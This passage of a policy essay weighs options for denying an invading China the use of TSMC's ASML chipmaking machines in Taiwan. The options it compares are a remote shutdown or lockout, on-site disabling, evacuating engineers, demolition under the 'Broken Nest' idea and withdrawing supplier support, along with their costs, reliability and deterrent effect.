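Suppose V is 10 billion euros, an invented figure. If a false alarm costs 0.3 billion euros, roughly the cost of halting production for a day, a remote shutdown makes sense once p exceeds 3 per cent. Baazil and Koc estimate that blowing up TSMC would destroy roughly 50 billion euros' worth of chipmaking machines. At that cost, p would have to exceed 83 per cent to justify demolition. A government could therefore order a remote shutdown while it was still quite unsure, but it should hold back from demolition until the fabs were almost lost.

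This advantage depends on the shutdown lasting. If staff in the fab could restart the machines the same day, the shutdown might be worth only 0.1 billion euros, and p would have to exceed 75 per cent.

Besides its financial cost, a shutdown could cause panic in Taiwan and might convince Beijing that its enemies expected war. The Dutch government may lack the legal power to make ASML act, so ministers and company lawyers could spend the first hours of an invasion arguing.

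Baazil and Koc write that ASML and TSMC have an emergency plan ready in case an exercise turns into a real invasion. If so, the companies may already have agreed who would decide on a shutdown. But Baazil and Koc give no details, and the claim comes at the end of an introduction, just before they ask whether the rest of the world has a plan too.

### Getting the order to the machines

The October 2024 exercise began at 5 a.m. in Taiwan, when it was 11 p.m. in the Netherlands. If a real attack came at that hour, ASML would have to reach people with the right credentials at home. They would also have to verify the shutdown order, since a forged one could halt most of the world's production of advanced chips.

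The command would then have to reach Taiwan. *Thwarting Communications Blackout* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, counts 15 undersea cables linking the island to the outside world. People damaged Taiwan's cables 28 times between 2022 and 2025, including three cases of suspected or confirmed Chinese sabotage. China would have to cut all 15 to isolate Taiwan completely, but it might leave some intact to use for cyberattacks and disinformation. ASML might therefore still be able to reach the fabs on the first day.

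It would be unwise to count on a shutdown working during an invasion. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, supports the idea of a remote shutdown but warns that cut cables, cyberattacks and jamming could keep the command from arriving. In *Jason Hsu Testimony*, Hsu (2026) told a US congressional commission that Taiwan's chip industry uses its international links even to oversee production in real time. Chinese planners presumably know this and have read the reports about a kill switch.

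Satellites could help a little. CNAS says cables carry several orders of magnitude more data than satellites, but a stop command would need hardly any data. A software update containing a lockout could be much larger. The bigger difficulty is that ASML's commands travel through PDF Solutions' private network to a server in the fab, and someone would need to have connected that server to a satellite terminal beforehand. Taiwan also cannot rely on Starlink, the largest satellite network, for political and regulatory reasons. It has turned to OneWeb, which McKinney considers easier to jam because its satellites do not pass data to one another.

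TSMC might itself cut the connection ASML would use to shut down the machines remotely. An invasion would probably come with heavy cyberattacks, and the standard defence is to disconnect important systems from outside networks. TSMC has been especially careful about this since its computer virus outbreak in 2018. Isolating the fabs to keep Chinese hackers out would also keep ASML out, unless the two companies had planned for this.

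TSMC's own control rooms would have a better chance of reaching the machines than ASML would. 9DASHLINE's *Ukraine's real lesson for Taiwan's communications resilience* warns that if China cuts the cables, Taiwan may lose access to services hosted abroad and have to rely on its domestic network. An instruction sent within a fab would not need even that network, but someone in the control room would have to be willing to send it and not be under armed threat.

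A power failure would stop the machines without any command. In the FDD game, the loss of imported fuel roughly halved the capacity of Taiwan's grid, and players had to choose between powering public services and powering fabs, according to AllMind. After a long blockade, many EUV machines might already be idle when the troops arrived. The outage would not stop the invader from running them later, and a server without power could not pass on a lockout.

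### Confirmation and recovery

If ASML sent a shutdown command and then lost contact with a machine, it could not tell whether the machine had locked or somebody had cut the cable before the command arrived. Only someone in the building could reliably confirm which had happened. Governments would need to know, because they might next have to decide whether to bomb the fabs.

Disabling most of the machines might not be enough. If the command reached 80 of 100 machines, the invader would still have 20 working ones. About that many could supply a military with chips for one to three years, using parts from the others. The 80 locked machines could provide those parts, unless the working machines would not run with unrecognised parts.

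The invader could recover from a plain stop command within hours if TSMC's engineers cooperated, willingly or not. A lockout that needed ASML's credentials would be much harder to undo, and coercion would achieve little if nobody in Taiwan had those credentials. Soldiers could still force the engineers to help Chinese specialists study the software. Judging by the Polish trains, the first machine would probably take the longest to unlock, and the rest would follow quickly.

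Richard Gordon, a former analyst at the research firm Gartner, points out in *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* that neither method would keep China from taking a machine apart to learn how it works. This is an argument for destroying the machines, although even a wrecked machine would contain a lot of useful parts and information.

### Disabling the machines on site

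The table compares a remote shutdown with the alternatives. Its last column combines estimates given earlier with inferences about methods that nobody has tried on EUV machines.

| Method | What it needs on the day | Can Taiwan reverse it if the invasion fails? | How long it might stop an invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A working connection | Yes, within hours | Hours to days with skilled staff |
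| Lockout | A connection, or a trigger built in earlier | Yes, with ASML's help | Probably weeks or months |
| Removing or damaging parts | Willing staff and several hours | Yes, if they kept the parts safe | Possibly years |
| Evacuating engineers | Transport and early warning | Yes | Depends on who stays |
| Demolition | Explosives or missiles | No | Many years |
| Withdrawal of support | Nothing | Yes | Months for most machines, up to three years for a few |

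TSMC's engineers could disable the machines more thoroughly on site than ASML could remotely. They know which parts are hardest to replace, and they can spoil the optics with a little contamination. If removing one important part from each machine took half an hour, ten teams could disable a hundred machines in five hours.

The teams disabling the machines would have to coordinate. If each team damaged something different, the invader could combine the good parts into working machines. If every team removed the same part, and someone also took the spares, the invader could not do this. Removing parts is also better than smashing them, because Taiwan could put them back if it won. But the parts would have to leave the island or go somewhere the invader could not find, and many EUV parts are too large or delicate to carry out in a hurry.

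Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider sabotage in which Taiwan would subtly impair its fabs by exploiting weak points in the manufacturing process. Subtle damage has an advantage over an obvious lock, because an invader may spend months looking for the cause of faulty chips before knowing what to fix.

Any such plan depends on how people behave during an invasion. Engineers might refuse to wreck machines they had spent their careers looking after, or might go home to their families. Those who stayed could expect punishment from the occupiers. TSMC could train a small group in advance, but somebody might then leak the plan or carry it out by mistake.

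Evacuating engineers would protect them from coercion and leave the invader with fewer people who understand the machines. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that US officials had sped up preparations for an evacuation, according to Asia Times (2022). Taiwan News reported that Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, said the military's war games included no such evacuation. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, writes that American planners have considered both evacuating engineers and sending troops to protect the fabs.

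An evacuation would have to begin before China closed the airspace, so it too would depend on advance warning. Flying out thousands of engineers and their families would be impossible to hide and could damage morale. ASML's own staff would be easier to fly out, since there are fewer of them and many have foreign passports. That would remove some of the people best able to keep the machines running.

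### Demolition and "Broken Nest"

Baazil and Koc do not say who in the Pentagon suggested blowing up TSMC to keep ASML's machines out of Chinese hands, or whether anyone turned the idea into an order or a target list. Large militaries consider plans they never adopt, but several Americans close to power have said similar things in public.

Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, suggested in November 2022 that the United States would never allow China to take the fabs intact. He said the fabs would give China a stronger monopoly over chips than OPEC has over oil, according to Asia Times. Elbridge Colby, Donald Trump's nominee to lead policy at the Pentagon, had said it would be imperative to destroy TSMC if China tried to capture it. He did not want to leave this to Taiwan's government or military, according to *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

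Supporters of a shutdown often compare it to the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in July 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands. Kumar says many people now consider the attack a model for dealing with TSMC. The comparison is not very reassuring for Taiwan, because Britain attacked a recent ally that had already surrendered.

In 2021, McKinney and Harris had proposed a different plan, in which Taiwan would deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs, perhaps with an automatic mechanism triggered once somebody had confirmed an invasion. Their title, "Broken Nest," comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. They argued that the United States could no longer be sure of defeating an invasion, and that instead of threatening a great-power war over Taiwan, it should help Taiwan convince Beijing that conquest would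 do China more harm than good. The United States would offer refuge to the engineers, and allies would prepare sanctions on chip exports to China. Taiwan might also aim missiles at Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai.

They cited as a precedent Sweden's threat to wreck its own iron ore mines during the Second World War to deter a German invasion. They admitted that their plan accepted that China could probably conquer Taiwan and meant preparing to destroy valuable infrastructure, and that Beijing might not believe the threat. They thought none of their proposed punishments would be enough on its own, but that the combination might work.

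Kumar describes the article as a call to bomb TSMC but leaves out its purpose. McKinney later stressed that the United States was never meant to act alone and that the choice would be Taiwan's. He says a Chinese disinformation campaign spread the claim that Washington planned to blow up TSMC and left out that this would be a response to an invasion.

In May 2023 the US congressman Seth Moulton said at a conference that the United States should tell China it would "blow up" TSMC if China invaded. Chiu replied that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported. At the same conference Michèle Flournoy, a former US defence official, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that Flournoy assumes the United States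 would keep buying chips from occupied Taiwan.

Demolition could also weaken Taiwan while it was still fighting. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that the island's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, though it could presumably stockpile them. Yadav and Reason concluded that a threat to destroy the fabs would have limited credibility. That seems right for a threat made by Taiwan, whose people would have to live with the loss if the invasion failed. It is less clear for a threat made by Washington, which would gain more from denying China the fabs and lose less if they were destroyed.

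### Whether withdrawing support is enough

Taiwanese officials have mostly argued that there is no need to destroy anything. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told parliament that TSMC could not keep producing without components from around the world, citing ASML as an example. According to Taiwan News, he said this would be true even if China owned TSMC.

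*Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank in New York, reaches the same conclusion by looking at American suppliers. It argues that the United States could make the fabs inoperable by barring companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supporting them. A fab needs these companies' machines as well as ASML's, so an invader who got the EUV machines working could still be unable to make chips.

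By the same reasoning, a remote shutdown may be unnecessary. Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China analyst at the Dutch institute Clingendael, said it would be enough for ASML to do nothing more for the machines, according to IO+'s *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024). Gordon likewise asked why anyone would bother to disable equipment that was so hard to run without ASML.

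McKinney replies that telling China the fabs would be useless comes close to inviting it to take them, because nobody is then preparing to stop it. This argument is weak, since an officer in Beijing who believed Chen would see no value in seizing the fabs. McKinney's second argument is stronger. He expects Chinese engineers to find a good enough solution in time, as they have with DUV machines. Withdrawing support would end normal commercial production within months, but it might leave a small fleet of machines printing chips for one to three years.

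A lockout would therefore be most valuable in the years after support ended but before the machines failed. A two-month lockout would do little more than delay the invader, but after a two-year lockout the machines might never run well again.

### Whether a known shutdown deters

Proponents of supply-chain deterrence have recently worried that it is weakening. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that trade prevents war less through its volume than through goods that only one firm or country can supply. A country that seizes an oil field gets the oil, but China would not get what ASML, Zeiss and the Japanese chemical makers supply to TSMC by seizing the company. Pham and Scholten interpret the reported kill switch as a message that even a successful invasion would capture "factories that produce nothing".

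They also think that American export controls are weakening this protection. A China that has already lost access to advanced chips and machines has less to lose from a war and more reason to develop its own. McKinney made the same argument in 2024. Both may overstate the effect so far. Pham and Scholten report that Washington recently cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip, which TSMC makes, to around ten Chinese companies. They put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15 per cent, against 74 per cent for the United States.

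McKinney considers a remote shutdown, which he calls a "soft kill", cleaner than demolition in some ways. It could disable all the machines almost at once, it would be less likely to go off by accident, and involving ASML and the Dutch government would make the threat more credible. He writes that the Dutch government has practiced using it, but Bloomberg reported only that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion. Involving a third party could also make the threat less credible, because China is a large market for ASML and could threaten to shut the company out.

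His argument contains a tension. When critics said that destroying the fabs would lock in the worst outcome, he answered that this was the point, because a less permanent outcome deters less. By that standard, a shutdown that Chinese engineers might undo in a few months is a poor deterrent.

CFR rejects the idea that chips would decide whether China invades. It argues that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if the island were poor and agrarian, and that a government that chose war would already have accepted the economic cost. *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*, in Tom's Hardware, similarly warns against judging Beijing by business logic when its leader might be seeking glory or a legacy. McKinney replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded, so the consequences clearly matter to Beijing, and the loss of chips need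 only be one of them.

A hypothetical example illustrates their disagreement. Suppose China's leaders value control of Taiwan at 100 and working fabs at another 5. A shutdown certain to succeed would reduce the prize from 105 to 100, or by just under 5 per cent. If they gave it a 40 per cent chance of success, it would reduce the expected prize by 2, or less than 2 per cent. Reductions this small could change their decision only if they were already close to undecided. McKinney himself says the improvement is on the margin and hard to measure.

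The 40 per cent in this example is invented, but there is reason to doubt that a shutdown would work, because nobody has publicly demonstrated one. ASML could remove the doubt by stopping a machine in front of witnesses, but China would learn a good deal about the method, and every other customer would see the demonstration too. Since the leak to Bloomberg, China has known enough to prepare for a shutdown, but it can't be sure whether one would work.

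The deterrent could also backfire. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that by taking Taiwan, China could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. If Beijing mainly wanted to deprive the United States of chips, a shutdown would help it do so.

The same problem affects the "silicon shield", Taiwan's older hope that America will defend the island because it needs the fabs. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention. He worries that TSMC's plan to spend $250 billion on ten plants in the United States will draw Washington into a conflict over Taiwan. A reliable shutdown would somewhat support his case, because the United States would no longer have to fight to keep the machines from China. Taiwan might lose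 more from weakening that reason to defend it than it gained from making the fabs less attractive to China.

Gerrit van der Wees, a former Dutch diplomat, told IO+ that by the time ASML shut anything down, the chips would already be in the ships and planes on their way to Taiwan. He was arguing that ASML should stop selling machines to China, but his point applies to any shutdown, because disabling the machines could not affect the invading forces, though it could affect what China gained from winning.

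### What a shutdown route costs

Anyone who broke into a system for remotely stopping EUV machines could use it to stop them. China would have an obvious reason to try, since halting TSMC's production during a blockade would put great pressure on Taiwan without firing a shot. FDD says Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have moved from gaining access to foreign networks to preparing to disrupt them. The damage could also extend beyond Taiwan. At 2,000 euros a minute for each machine, stopping all 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide would cost about 900 million euros a day.

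Precautions would make a remote shutdown safer but harder to use in a war. ASML could require two senior people to approve it, but one of them might be unreachable. It could require the fab to confirm every command, which would stop most hackers but also let an invader who held the fab block the shutdown. The machines could instead lock when a licence lapsed, which would require no shutdown command, but hackers could then attack the computers that renew the licences. If 30-day licences were renewed weekly, ASML would have at least 23 days to repair those computers before any machine stopped.

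If only three employees could shut down the machines, they might be unreachable when the order came. Giving 300 employees that ability would reduce this risk but make it more likely that one of them was angry, bribed or careless.

ASML's customers would have reason to object even if the route were perfectly secure. If ASML could stop TSMC's machines in Taiwan, it could presumably stop Intel's and Samsung's elsewhere, and a future government might press it to do so over a trade dispute. Chinese customers have more to fear, and in early 2024 they accounted for a record 49 per cent of ASML's machine sales, according to IO+. Those were DUV machines, which buyers can also get from Japan and, increasingly, from China. Pham and Scholten argue that every use of the supply chain as a weapon gives China another reason to stop depending on it, and a shutdown would be the most dramatic use so far.

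ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so it would not lose many sales soon if customers distrusted it. Distrust would be more likely to affect the terms on which they give ASML access to their machines. A chipmaker that suspected a hidden stop function could let ASML connect only while one of the chipmaker's engineers was watching. That would slow repairs in peacetime, and ASML would probably already be disconnected when an invasion began.
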